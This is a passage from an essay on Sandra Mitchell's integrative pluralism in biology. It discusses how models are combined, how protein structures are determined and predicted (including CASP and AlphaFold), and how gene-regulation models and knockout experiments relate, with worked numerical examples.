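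The result may be no use for the child's sister, whose fever might last just as long for another reason. Mitchell likewise says that much of what is true in a detailed model of one lake will not apply directly to its neighbour. An explanation of a single case is also harder to test, because someone who chooses among many possible causes after the event can usually find a combination that fits. The doctor's account is more credible if it predicts something the doctor did not use to build it, such as which bacterium the laboratory will find.

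This loss of generality fits a trade-off that the biologist Richard Levins proposed in the 1960s, in which modellers want generality, realism and precision but can in practice have only two at once. The balance u/s, for example, is general and precise but leaves out most of what happens in a real population, while a good model of one lake is realistic and may be precise but applies only to that lake. *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology* (2026) adds that a model which gives up generality can still predict a system accurately in a narrow range of conditions. It also notes that, even after sixty years of better instruments, biological systems have far more working parts than anyone can measure.

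### Why there is no general algorithm

Mitchell holds that no single theoretical framework and no simple algorithm will integrate models across biology. Her evidence is mainly the variety of cases that philosophers have collected. Darden and Maull found that one field may locate something that another field describes, identify the structure that performs a known function, or find the cause of a known effect. Bechtel added further patterns, such as using one field's research techniques to develop models in another. Brigandt also concludes that philosophers should analyse integration case by case. He describes work by Sabina Leonelli, who distinguishes between combining data on several levels of one species, combining data across species, and combining academic data with outside knowledge to improve health or the environment. These tasks need different methods and organisations, so success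 at one does not guarantee success at another.

The harmful allele gives a more direct argument against a general algorithm than the varied record, which does not prove that one is impossible. The same mutation rate u and strength of selection s lead to a frequency of 0.001 in one organism and 0.032 in another. A procedure given only u and s could not return the right frequency for both, because the frequency also depends on a fact about the organism.

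An algorithm that also had access to data could do more. Vittadello and Stumpf (2022), in *Open Problems in Mathematical Biology*, propose that computers should develop models automatically. The program would start from a simple "seed" model and repeatedly propose a change, such as an added or deleted term. It would fit the new version to the data and use a statistical score to decide whether the change was worthwhile. One common score, the Akaike information criterion, is

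AIC = −2 log L + 2k

where L is the probability of the data under the fitted model and k here is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises log L by more than 1.

Vittadello and Stumpf acknowledge serious difficulties. Fitting a model at every step takes a lot of computing, and modellers who alter a model's structure often find many alternatives that match the data almost equally well. Either the differences between these models do not affect the behaviour, or the data are too limited to show their effect. In the second case, the program could choose a model that fits past observations but fails in new conditions. Scientists also have to decide which terms the program may try and which data it receives, but once they have set up a problem, software could automate much of the integration. Mitchell's claim is strongest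 as a rejection of a universal recipe that needs no evidence about the case.

### Cases against integration

Scientists may also have good reasons to keep models separate. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) admire Mitchell's view and have used it in their own research, but in *Pluralism and complexity without integration?* they argue that it has limits. They give two examples in which they think integration is undesirable and a more general argument that it is sometimes impossible.

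Their first example, taken from the philosopher Melinda Fagan, is research on stem cells, which can renew themselves or turn into specialised cells. Most researchers in the field do experiments to find the molecules responsible, partly so that they can control the cells for medical use. A smaller group builds mathematical networks, in which each node stands for a gene or its product, to find general conditions under which a cell will specialise or permanently lose its ability to become other types of cell. The experimenters object that the networks do not correspond to any real set of genes, and the modellers object that the experiments reveal no general principles. Deulofeu and Suárez conclude that the two approaches cannot be integrated unless one group gives up its idea of a good explanation.

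However, this disagreement is about what to value, and the models themselves may be compatible. If an experimenter identified the genes that some of the nodes stand for, the network would predict what happens when one of those genes is switched off, and both groups could learn from the result. The researchers' attitudes explain why they have little interest in such work.

Deulofeu and Suárez take their other example from work on bone fracture by Robert Batterman and Sara Green. At the scale of a whole bone, engineers can treat the material as uniform. At an intermediate scale, it consists of a dense outer tissue and a spongy tissue of tiny struts, whose arrangement helps determine how easily the bone breaks. At a still smaller scale, it consists of sheets of mineral crystals, collagen and water. Models at this smallest scale give the same density for young people, old people and people with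 osteoporosis, so they don't help predict who is likely to break a bone. Deulofeu and Suárez argue that adding these models would make the explanation worse.

They are right about that question, but their conclusion doesn't hold for every question. In brittle bone disease, inherited faults in collagen make bones break easily, so an explanation has to include the molecular scale. The intermediate model also supplies the density used in the fracture equations, which is a modest form of integration. In a footnote, Deulofeu and Suárez mention research on the heart's electrical activity in which scientists say they need every scale from the ion channels in single cells to the whole organ. Mitchell can accept the bone example because she asks scientists to integrate the models that matter for their purpose, and some purposes need only one. In her own discussion of malaria, she says a government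 may be able to reduce the disease by draining swamps, without considering the genetics of resistance.

The claim that integration can be impossible would be more damaging if true. Deulofeu and Suárez argue that in some networks the overall structure determines the behaviour and the parts have no causal role of their own. The same mathematics can apply to ecosystems, tornadoes and the World Wide Web, which are made of very different things. If they are right, a model of the parts would contribute nothing in these cases.

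A standard result about random networks illustrates the idea. A large network has one big connected piece when its nodes average more than one link each, and breaks into small fragments when the average falls below one, whether the nodes are computers or species. But the nature of the parts affects whether a network stays above that threshold. A predator that loses its usual prey can create a new link by switching to another, which a broken cable cannot do. To work out how many extinctions a food web can survive, an ecologist therefore needs to know how its predators respond to losing prey, as well as how many links it has. Deulofeu and Suárez could reply that the predators merely make up the network, but if changing a part changes what the whole network does, the part has a causal role in the ordinary sense.

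*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) also notes that biologists often use dynamical models, which describe change over time, to add detail to very abstract models of network structure. So scientists do integrate such network models in at least some cases. Deulofeu and Suárez describe their own argument about networks as schematic and in need of development.

Deulofeu and Suárez's paper appeared in *Sandra Mitchell's Lullius Lectures* (2023), an issue of Theoria that has an essay by Mitchell and six commentaries but no separate reply to the critics. Mitchell's essay does not mention them, but parts of it bear on their argument. She accepts that the structure of a network, rather than the properties of its nodes, can explain why a biological system is stable. She also describes influences that run both ways between a whole and its parts. Birds form a flock by following simple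 rules, such as staying close without colliding. Living in the flock can then change what each bird learns and therefore the rules it follows, which changes the flock. To refute her, a critic would need a biological system in which the influence ran only from the whole to its parts, and Deulofeu and Suárez have not yet described one in detail.

According to the same essay, scientists can simply combine models, without integrating them, if the features that one model omits and another includes are causally independent, divide neatly into separate parts, or nest as parts within wholes. This test is useful, but scientists usually have to run experiments, as the yeast researchers did, to find out whether a system passes it.

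### Unifying models or making more of them

Mathematical biologists have a related dispute about where to put their effort. Vittadello and Stumpf think their field needs more unification. Physicists can often derive the form of a model from first principles such as the conservation of energy, whereas biologists usually have to start with an informed guess. Vittadello and Stumpf want biologists to define their concepts rigorously and prove general theorems about them, as mathematicians do. They have also developed methods for comparing the structure of models written in different mathematical languages. If two apparently unrelated models share a structure, biologists may discover a general principle and avoid publishing many small variations. *Open Problems in Mathematical Biology* suggests that the field lacks the mathematical maturity of theoretical physics. *From reductionism to realism*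 (2025) rejects the description of the field as immature and cites successes such as Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse.

In *The Lost Art of Mathematical Modelling*, Gyllingberg, Birhane and Sumpter (2023) argue for the opposite priority and cite Mitchell in support. They think mathematical biologists spend too much time analysing existing models and too little creating new ones. Their example of misplaced generality is a method for deriving equations for infinitely large groups of moving individuals, whether birds, fish or cells. Biologists more often want to know how a wave of escape passes through a school of fish, or which pigeon leads a flock, and the general equations give them little help with this.

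The two sides have more in common than their slogans suggest. Vittadello and Stumpf recommend considering many models when the data are varied, and they accept that large systems can follow principles that are hard to see in their parts. Gyllingberg and colleagues, for their part, describe a model in which they joined two existing ones. Many fish swim in bursts, alternating between acceleration and gliding. To explain this, the researchers adapted equations for the firing of a neuron and coupled them to the fish's speed:

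db/dt = b − b³/3 − v + c

dv/dt = g(b) − kv

Here b is the drive to burst, v is the speed, and c takes the place of the external current in the neuron model. The function g(b) switches propulsion on as b rises, and kv is the drag of the water. When b is high the fish speeds up, but the higher speed then lowers b through the −v term. Propulsion stops, drag slows the fish, and b can rise again. The model is a local theoretical unification in Mitchell's sense. It reproduces the way one fish speeds up when another moves ahead, though it does not closely match recordings of real guppies. Gyllingberg and colleagues present it as a first test of whether the mechanism is plausible.

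Gyllingberg and colleagues go further than Mitchell in tolerating contradictions. A well-known model of schools, named after the physicist Tamás Vicsek, gives every fish a constant speed, which is incompatible with bursting and gliding. They accept both as different views of the same fish, and they attribute to Mitchell the idea that explanations need not be logically compatible. But Mitchell tolerates conflicting idealisations only until scientists apply the models to a particular fish.

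The difference matters for prediction. Suppose a fish speeds up to 20 centimetres per second, glides down to 10, and averages 15 over each one-second cycle. If it swims straight, the constant-speed model correctly predicts that it will travel 9 metres in a minute. For the next tenth of a second, the model predicts 1.5 centimetres, but the true distance could be anything from about 1 to 2. A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its predictions are reliable. For the distance this fish travels, the domain includes minutes but not tenths of a second. For other questions, a longer period may not help. Real fish keep their distance from each other mainly by changing speed, so a model that lets them respond only by turning could be wrong about the spacing of a pair over any period.

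## Protein folding and protein structure

Proteins allow a stricter test of these ideas than an insect colony or a lake does, because scientists can often check a combined model against a measured structure. In *After Fifty Years, Why Are Protein X-ray Crystallographers Still in Business?* (2017), Mitchell and the structural biologist Angela Gronenborn applied integrative pluralism to proteins. The title refers to an old hope that theorists would predict a protein's structure from its chemical formula and put the experimenters out of work. Bolinska replied that a protein in a given environment needs only one model, and that the apparent integration is really inference from one environment to another.

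### How a protein folds

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, usually 50 to 2,000 of them. There are twenty common kinds, and their order along the chain is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded proteins in a test tube and found that they refolded by themselves, which suggested that the sequence alone determines the shape.

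Later in that decade, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could not find its shape by trying every possibility. If each amino acid could take only three positions, a chain of 100 would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion shapes per second, a complete search would take more than 10²⁷ years, but many proteins of this size fold in less than a second.

The search must therefore be guided. If each amino acid could find its correct position independently and then stay there, the chain would need at most 3 × 100 = 300 trials. In real folding, the best position for one amino acid depends on others, but favourable contacts tend to persist once they form.

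### Three models of folding

A physicist can model folding with free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of a shape with the disorder of the chain and its surroundings. At equilibrium, shapes with low free energy are the most common. If the folded form has a free energy lower than the unfolded form by ΔG, then

unfolded molecules / folded molecules = e^(−ΔG/RT)

where T is the temperature and R is a constant. At 25 °C, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. If ΔG is 20 kilojoules per mole, about one molecule in 3,200 is unfolded at any moment. If ΔG is only 10, about one in 60 is. The difference between these cases is roughly the energy of one hydrogen bond, so a small error in the model can matter a great deal.

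According to Mitchell, the physical model includes temperature and pressure but treats water as uniform. Chemical models describe water more realistically, as molecules that bond with each other and with some amino acids. Oily amino acids tend to end up in the protein's interior, away from the water. But chemical models leave out the other molecules in a living cell.

Biological models include the other molecules in the cell. A cell is crowded, and a half-folded chain can stick to its neighbours before it finishes folding. Proteins called chaperones help to prevent this. If a chain folds at a rate of 1 per second and sticks at a rate of 0.1 per second, the fraction that folds is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If crowding raises the sticking rate to 1 per second, half of the chains fold, and if chaperones then reduce it to 0.05 per second, about 95% do. Neither of the other two models includes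 the sticking rate.

Mitchell thinks these models are compatible and can inform each other, but are hard to translate into one another. Bolinska puts more weight on what they share. Some chaperones enclose a chain in a protected chamber, where it folds much as chains did in Anfinsen's test tube. Acidity, metal ions and chaperones all act on the same chemical properties of the amino acids. In a beehive, by contrast, genes, learning and the supply of nectar are very different kinds of causes.

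Shared causes should make the folding models easier to combine, but biologists still use the models to answer different questions. A list of low-energy shapes does not give the fraction of chains that reach them in a particular cell. A biologist could therefore need only one model of a protein's final structure but several to explain how the protein folds into it. Mitchell and Gronenborn's dispute with Bolinska is mainly about the final structure.

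### How experiments yield a structure

In X-ray crystallography, researchers purify a protein and grow a crystal in which many copies of it line up in a regular pattern. They fire X-rays at the crystal. Electrons in the protein scatter the rays into a pattern of spots, and a computer uses the spots to map where the electrons are. The researchers fit atoms into the map and adjust their positions until the spots that the model predicts match the measured ones.

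Distances at this scale are usually given in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. In a map with a resolution of 2 Å, atoms closer together than that blur into one, so more structures fit a blurrier map.

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on dissolved protein. Researchers place the sample in a strong magnetic field and use radio waves to probe the nuclei of its atoms. Nuclei that are close together affect each other's signals, which gives the researchers a list of approximate distances. A computer then searches for shapes that satisfy both the distances and the rules of chemistry. Usually many shapes do, so researchers publish a set of them, typically 20 to 100, called a structure ensemble.

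The two methods can give different results because the protein is in different surroundings. Molecules in a crystal press against their neighbours, while dissolved ones move more freely, and the temperature and acidity usually differ too. Researchers also sometimes cut off part of a protein to help it crystallise. Either method can also lead to a mistake. In 1950 Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz considered twenty possible structures for keratin, the protein in hair, and chose the wrong one, rejecting another that was fairly close to the truth.

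### Joint refinement

Researchers can also use both kinds of data to build one structure, a method called joint refinement. They first correct for known biases. For example, the NMR signal between two nuclei falls with the sixth power of their distance, so moments of close contact dominate it. If two nuclei spend half their time 3 Å apart and half 6 Å apart, their average distance is 4.5 Å, but the distance calculated from the signal is about 3.4 Å. Taking that figure literally would make the structure too compact. Researchers might also give less weight to crystal data from regions that touch a neighbouring molecule.

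The next step is to compare the structures that each set of data allows. Suppose the corrected X-ray data are consistent with structures A, B, C and D, and the corrected NMR data with C, D and E. The researcher keeps the overlap:

{A, B, C, D} ∩ {C, D, E} = {C, D}

Neither experiment could narrow the choice to two structures alone. Further data might then decide between C and D.

If the overlap is empty, at least one assumption is wrong. One team may have misread its data, or a correction may have been too small. The computer may have missed some possible structures. The protein may also have different shapes in the two samples, or move between several shapes in one of them. The researchers cannot tell from the empty overlap which of these happened, so they have to go back to the experiments.

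A non-empty overlap can also mislead. Suppose the protein has structure B in the crystal and E in solution. Each experiment correctly allowed the true structure for its own sample, but the overlap {C, D} contains neither. Keeping the overlap makes sense only if the structure is essentially the same in both samples. Bolinska makes this point against Mitchell and Gronenborn. One structural model can correct another only if both describe the same structure, just as one thermometer can correct another only if both measure the same temperature.

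Real programs do not compare short lists. They search for a structure that minimises a total such as

chemical strain + w₁ × (X-ray misfit) + w₂ × (NMR misfit)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how far the researcher trusts each source. This can hide an empty overlap. Suppose both weights are 1, the strain is equal for all candidates, and any misfit above 2 is unacceptable. Structure B has an X-ray misfit of 1 and an NMR misfit of 9, and E has the reverse, so both total 10. A structure halfway between them might score 4 on each, for a total of 8. The program would choose it, though it fits neither experiment. Researchers therefore need to check each misfit separately. They also test the finished structure against data that they kept out of the search.

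### Integration or extrapolation

Mitchell and Gronenborn see such methods as integrative pluralism in practice. Each technique gives partial information about a protein, and researchers can use each model to find errors in another. They also argue that prediction from sequence alone had succeeded only for small proteins, so theorists needed experimental models to reduce the number of shapes their programs had to search.

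Their most disputed example involves two related enzymes, A2 and A3G. Crystallographers had found that a shortened form of A2 assembled into a V-shaped group of four, and researchers inferred that A3G did the same. A later NMR study of full-length A2 in solution found no such group. Mitchell and Gronenborn concluded that each method had produced the right model for its sample, and that A3G might resemble either one or neither.

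Bolinska thinks this accepts both results too quickly. A difference between two environments does not show that both models are correct. She cites the protein ETS1, which Gronenborn's own group had studied by NMR. When a later crystal structure disagreed with theirs, the researchers rechecked their original data and found that they had misinterpreted it. If they had assumed that each model was right in its own context, they would have had no reason to recheck the data.

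Bolinska also argues that Mitchell and Gronenborn should have asked why the A2 models differed. Part of the answer is that the crystallised protein lacked a section that strongly affects folding. If A3G has a similar section, that is a reason to distrust the crystal model as a guide to A3G, but the same reason doesn't apply to the NMR model. She takes "integrating" the models to mean extrapolating from one protein and environment to another, which requires researchers to judge whether the differences matter.

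This is the basis of Bolinska's modest monism, the view that each protein has one model in each physical context and that these models are compatible. The objection that Mitchell's view collapses into monism is harder to answer for proteins than for hives. Merging models of a hive can obscure what each cause contributed, but Bolinska argues that once researchers have a protein structure that fits all the data, they no longer need the earlier models to understand it.

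They may still need the data to justify the structure and let others check it, as Bolinska accepts. Her account fits the ETS1 case better than Mitchell and Gronenborn's does. But it depends on context usually having a weak and predictable effect on folding, which is less certain for proteins that change shape.

### What would decide between them

Some amino acid sequences form a spiral in one protein and a flat strand in another. Modest monism can easily accommodate this, since the contexts differ. *New prediction categories in CASP15* separates this situation from two others, one in which a protein has several shapes in the same context and one in which the data are too poor to single out one structure. Of the three, only a protein with several shapes in the same context seriously challenges Bolinska's position.

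The bacterial protein TrhW is an example. *Solution characterization of TrhW, a type 4 secretion system regulatory protein* tested structural models against X-ray scattering from the dissolved protein, which reveals its overall size and shape. The misfit statistic is close to 1 when a model matches the data to within measurement error. The best single structure scored 34.99, a mixture of two structures scored 1.94, and a mixture of five scored 1.37. One structure is clearly not enough, but the small improvement from two structures to five may partly reflect the fact that models with more structures can fit data more flexibly.

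Bolinska could reply that each molecule still has one shape at any instant, and that a weighted mixture is itself a single model. This seems reasonable if one mixture reproduces every measurement. Mitchell's side would gain support if scientists measured a protein by several techniques under the same conditions and still needed separate models that they could not merge without losing information. Bolinska says such a finding would be a reason to reconsider her view.

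A 2024 prediction contest ran something close to this test. Its organisers asked researchers to model a flexible six-amino-acid link between two parts of a bacterial protein, then compared the entries with X-ray scattering data and with NMR data on the directions of bonds. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both, and those that best fitted the scattering data did not rank highly on the NMR data. This does not yet favour pluralism, because better methods might find a mixture of shapes that fits both. If better methods kept failing as the measurements improved, Bolinska's position would be harder to defend.

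### What learned prediction changed

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Researchers predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet made public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold2 matched the accuracy of experiments for many single proteins. The best predictions that year had a median score above 90 out of 100.

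AlphaFold2 learned from structures that experimenters had already solved. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If a change at one position in the chain often accompanies a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines such clues with patterns from its training, predicts a structure, and estimates the prediction's accuracy at each position.

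Predicting the structure of single proteins is now close to a solved problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024, for every target, at least one entrant predicted the overall fold correctly. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) found almost no gain in accuracy over 2022, probably because most predictions were already as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows. Predictions also helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures.

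Complexes of several proteins are harder to predict. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a median score of about 0.8 for the best predictions of which amino acids touch across the boundary between proteins. For example, a prediction that listed 50 contacts would score 0.8 if 40 of them were real and the true total was also 50. Results were especially weak for antibodies bound to their targets, with three of eight predicted poorly. An antibody and its target do not evolve together over many generations, so their sequences lack the paired changes that AlphaFold uses.

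Newer networks have not removed the difficulty. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a large open atlas of structures predicted by ESMFold2. But on 18 complexes from the 2024 contest, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.45 out of 1 for ESMFold2, 0.49 for a modified version of it, and 0.51 for AlphaFold3.

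Results were worst for proteins and other molecules with more than one shape. Of ten such targets in 2024, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that, apart from that one prediction, entrants generally missed the details that distinguish one shape from another.

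Fold-switching proteins are an extreme case, because part of the chain rearranges into a different fold. Human lymphotactin, an immune signalling protein, has two unrelated folds that are both common under the same conditions. One activates a receptor and the other binds to sugars on cell surfaces. More generally, Kryshtafovych and colleagues note a dispute over whether networks succeed on proteins with several shapes only when their training data included all the relevant shapes. In the 2022 contest, however, several groups predicted a previously unseen rearrangement caused by a single mutation.

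These networks still predict little about how proteins behave in cells. AlphaFold3 accepts other molecules, such as DNA or a drug, as input, but not the temperature, the acidity or how crowded the cell is. It also does not estimate how many chains will misfold. Even a correct structure may not be enough to predict what a protein does. When CASP asked entrants to predict how strongly drug-like molecules bind to a protein, the predicted rankings agreed only modestly with experiment, and they did not improve after entrants received the experimental structures.

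CASP held its next round in 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team ran several prediction programs in parallel and selected the best resulting structures. The article gives rankings but not accuracy scores, so it does not show how much the weak areas improved.

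### One model or many?

AlphaFold can be read as support for monism, because a biologist who once needed a physical simulation, a library of related structures and much judgement can now often use one program. General-purpose AI models have begun to do similar work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by such models bound to five targets.

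But AlphaFold was trained on data from decades of experiments. It did not derive structures from physics alone, which Mitchell and Gronenborn had said theorists could not generally do. A workshop report, IUCr's *The Evolving Role of Macromolecular Crystallography (MX) in Structural Biology*, credits crystallography facilities with much of the data behind these advances and describes predictions as hypotheses that still need experimental tests. The general-purpose models also depend on earlier results. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately without them.

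This history does not by itself support pluralism about structure. A network that learns from many solved proteins and predicts the structure of a new one is extrapolating, as Bolinska describes. Its success confirms that for most single proteins the sequence matters more than the context. For a stable protein, her account now looks better than Mitchell and Gronenborn's.

The case for several models is stronger where extrapolation fails. In 2024 the most successful group at predicting antibody complexes combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method that tries many ways of fitting two molecules together. *Hidden Structural States of Proteins Revealed by Conformer Selection with AlphaFold-NMR* describes a method that uses AlphaFold to generate many candidate shapes and NMR data to choose among them. The method adds a second shape only if this improves the match with the measured flexibility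 of the chain. More training might eventually make such combinations unnecessary, but *ConforNets* notes that experimental data on proteins with several shapes are extremely scarce.

Running more programs helps only if researchers can recognise the best answer. For almost every drug-like molecule in the 2024 contest, at least one group predicted its position accurately, but most individual methods failed on many of the molecules. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the groups that produced the best models of complexes were not much better than other groups at ranking them. Confidence scores help researchers choose among models of a single protein, but a biologist who suspects that the protein has a second shape still needs an experiment that could reveal it.

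## Gene regulation

A protein's structure does not determine how much of it a cell makes. Almost every cell in a human body carries the same genes, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different sets of them. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived molecule that serves as the protein's template. Copying starts at a stretch of DNA called the promoter, and proteins called repressors can block copying by binding there.

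Biologists have several models even for a single gene with a single repressor. These models are more closely related than models of a beehive are, because each one reduces to the next under certain conditions. If one model could ever replace the others, it should be able to do so here.

### One gene, three models

The simplest model is a Boolean rule, which allows only two values. The gene is off when the repressor is present and on when it is absent. Biologists can join many such rules into a network without measuring any rates. If two genes repress each other, for example, the network has two stable states, each with one gene on and the other off. Researchers use larger networks to ask which combinations of active genes, and therefore which types of cell, can persist.

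A rate equation describes amounts:

dm/dt = b/(1 + (R/K)ⁿ) − gm

Here m is the average number of mRNAs per cell, b is the copying rate without the repressor, and g is the rate at which each mRNA breaks down. R is the amount of repressor, K is the amount that halves the copying rate, and n determines how sharply copying falls as R rises past K.

Suppose b is 10 per minute and g is 0.2 per minute. Without the repressor, a cell would have 10/0.2 = 50 mRNAs. If R/K = 3 and n = 2, copying slows to 10/(1 + 9) = 1 per minute, and the number of mRNAs settles at 1/0.2 = 5. The gene is off under the Boolean rule, although it is still running at a tenth of its full rate. With n = 8, the average number of mRNAs would be less than 0.01, and the rule would be nearly exact. The equation also predicts how quickly the number changes. If the repressor suddenly arrives in a cell with 50 mRNAs, about 11 remain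 after ten minutes.

The two models can predict qualitatively different behavior when a gene's own protein is its repressor. Under the Boolean rule, the gene switches on and off forever. In the rate equation, if the repressor keeps pace with the mRNA so that R/K = m/5, the number of mRNA molecules settles at 10, where copying and breakdown both run at 2 per minute. The predictions differ because the Boolean model implicitly includes a delay, since each step uses the previous step's value, while the equation assumes that the repressor responds at once. Some genes of this kind do oscillate, because cells take time to make the protein. To choose between the models, a biologist needs to know how long that takes.

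Both models leave out chance. A cell usually has only one or two copies of a gene, and at any moment each promoter is either blocked or free. A stochastic model treats blocking, copying and breakdown as random events. In the example, the repressor blocks the promoter 90% of the time. While the promoter is free, the cell makes 10 mRNAs per minute, so the average is still 0.1 × 50 = 5.

How the cells vary around that average depends on how fast the promoter switches. An mRNA lasts about five minutes. If the promoter switches many times in that period, the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, and the fraction of cells with no mRNA is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If the promoter instead stays free for 100 minutes on average and then blocked for 900, the average is still 5 mRNAs per cell, but about 10% of the cells have around 50 each and about 90% have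 almost none.

For this model, the relative spread is

(standard deviation / mean)² = 1/M + ((1 − p)/p) × g/(g + k)

where M is the mean, p is the fraction of time that the promoter is free, and k is the sum of its two switching rates. The first term comes from the small number of molecules. It is 0.2 when M is 5 but only 0.0002 when M is 5,000. The second comes from the promoter. In the slow example it is about 8.5, and it stays at 8.5 however many mRNAs the cell makes, because the cell still has only one or two promoters. Large molecule numbers therefore reduce the stochastic model to the rate equation only if the promoter also switches quickly.

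When a gene switches on and off slowly, the rate equation still gives the right average for that gene, but it may fail for the next gene in a chain. Suppose the first gene makes a repressor of the second, and half the cells contain no repressor while the other half have R/K = 6. The equation gives 5 mRNAs for the second gene at the average R/K of 3. But half the cells have 50 mRNAs and the other half have about 1.4, so the actual average is nearly 26.

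Measuring mRNA from a whole dish of cells cannot distinguish fast switching from slow, because the average is 5 per cell in both cases. That average is enough to predict how much protein the dish will produce, but predicting how many cells can respond to a signal requires the stochastic model and measurements of single cells.

A monist such as Bolinska could reasonably say that only the stochastic model is needed, since the rate equation is a limit of that model and the Boolean rule is a limit of the rate equation. This seems right for one gene with known rates. But a stochastic model of twenty genes would need at least four rates for each gene, and researchers have rarely measured them all. A Boolean network of the same genes has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states, and a computer can check every one. Biologists keep the simpler models mainly because they lack measurements, which is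 a practical reason for pluralism rather than a principled one.

### When a missing gene makes no difference

Researchers often find out what a gene contributes by disabling it and looking for a change. In mice, they disable the gene in embryonic stem cells and then breed the resulting mice until some have no working copy. Mitchell describes these "knockout" experiments as an example of studying a system one part at a time.

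Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* examines how Mitchell uses knockout results. About 15% of knockouts die during development. Mitchell reports that up to 30% show little or no change, while another review puts the figure at 10–15%. The true figure is hard to establish because researchers may find no change for several reasons.

The experimenters may have missed the effect. Mice without a gene called MC5-R seemed normal in tests of growth, behaviour, reproduction and hormone levels. During an unrelated swimming test of stress, researchers noticed that these mice stayed wet longer than others. Their coats held nearly twice as much water because certain glands were not working properly. Boone also cites a German clinic that examined more than 80 knockout strains in detail and found previously unknown effects in 95% of them.

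Another possibility is that the gene does not matter much. Boone treats this conclusion as a last resort, because researchers who accept it will stop looking.

Finally, the rest of the system may have compensated. Sometimes a second copy of the gene does the same job. In other cases, Mitchell argues, the network reorganises, and the remaining genes interact in new ways. Zimmer (2008) describes an experiment in which researchers added random links between genes that control other genes in the bacterium E. coli, in 598 different ways. About 95% of the altered bacteria did fine, which suggests that a gene network can tolerate considerable change.

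Compensation can also come from further mutation. The Scientist reported that J. Marie Hardwick and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had found second mutations in many yeast knockout strains. A researcher who compares such a strain with normal yeast sees the combined effect of the knockout and the second mutation.

Many philosophers hold that causal relations are modular, which means that an experimenter can disrupt one of them without changing the others. Mitchell argues that if a gene network reorganises when a gene is removed, so that the other genes behave differently, the network is not modular, and biologists need new concepts of causation and new methods for studying it.

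Boone replies that feedback can explain the compensation without any failure of modularity. For example, a cell could have two copies of the self-repressing gene above, with their protein repressing both. Each gene makes 10/(1 + (m/5)²) mRNAs per minute, where m is now the total from both genes, and the total settles at about 13. When a researcher disables one gene, production at first falls by half, from 2.6 to 1.3 per minute. As the protein becomes scarcer, the other gene speeds up to 2 per minute, and the total settles at 10. That gene follows the same equation throughout, and only the amount of repressor changes.

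Boone's main evidence is a 2005 study of Purkinje cells, large brain neurons that fire in bursts. The bursts depend on sodium flowing into the cell. When Andrew Swensen and Bruce Bean partly blocked this flow with a drug, certain outward flows of potassium fell by about half, and the bursts continued. In mice that lacked the gene for one of the sodium channels, the cells also kept firing in bursts, mainly because more calcium flowed in. The cells compensated for a similar loss in two ways, one almost immediate and the other much slower. Boone argues that researchers could discover this only by assuming that they could disrupt one cause at a time and trace the consequences.

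Boone has the better argument about causation, and the advice to keep looking for hidden effects seems sound. But feedback is enough to mislead anyone who builds a model from single-gene effects. In the two-gene example, each knockout lowers the total by only 3, from 13 to 10. Adding the two effects predicts about 7 mRNAs in a cell with neither gene, but such a cell has none. The same error would arise for real yeast double mutants that die although each single mutant lives. A modeller who knew the feedback equation would avoid the error, but a table of single knockouts does not contain that equation.

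### Predicting gene activity from DNA

Researchers can work around the missing equations with machine learning. Instead of measuring K or g for each gene, they train a neural network to find patterns in large amounts of data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts from DNA how actively cells copy it into RNA and how they package it (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*).

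AlphaGenome takes a DNA sequence of up to a million letters and makes separate predictions for many types of human and mouse cells. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compares the predictions. This is useful because many mutations linked to disease lie outside genes, where they may affect a promoter or another control region.

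In the rate equation, a mutation that weakens the site where the repressor binds makes K larger. If K triples, R/K falls from 3 to 1 and the average number of mRNAs rises from 5 to 25. The site is part of the DNA in AlphaGenome's input, so the network could learn to predict this. But R/K also falls to 1 without the mutation if the cell makes only a third as much repressor. The average again rises to 25, while AlphaGenome's prediction stays the same because the DNA around the gene has not changed. AlphaGenome in effect holds R at its usual value in each type of cell. It is a partial model, and predicting the effect of a change in R requires a different one.

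### Virtual cells and simple baselines

"Virtual cell" models predict how a perturbation, such as raising or lowering the activity of one gene, will change the activity of all the other genes in a given type of cell. Mechanistic whole-cell simulations have a similar name but consist of explicit equations. Virtual cell models are trained on data from experiments in which researchers perturb many genes, usually one per cell, and then measure the mRNA in each cell. Several are foundation models, which first learned general patterns from millions of unperturbed cells.

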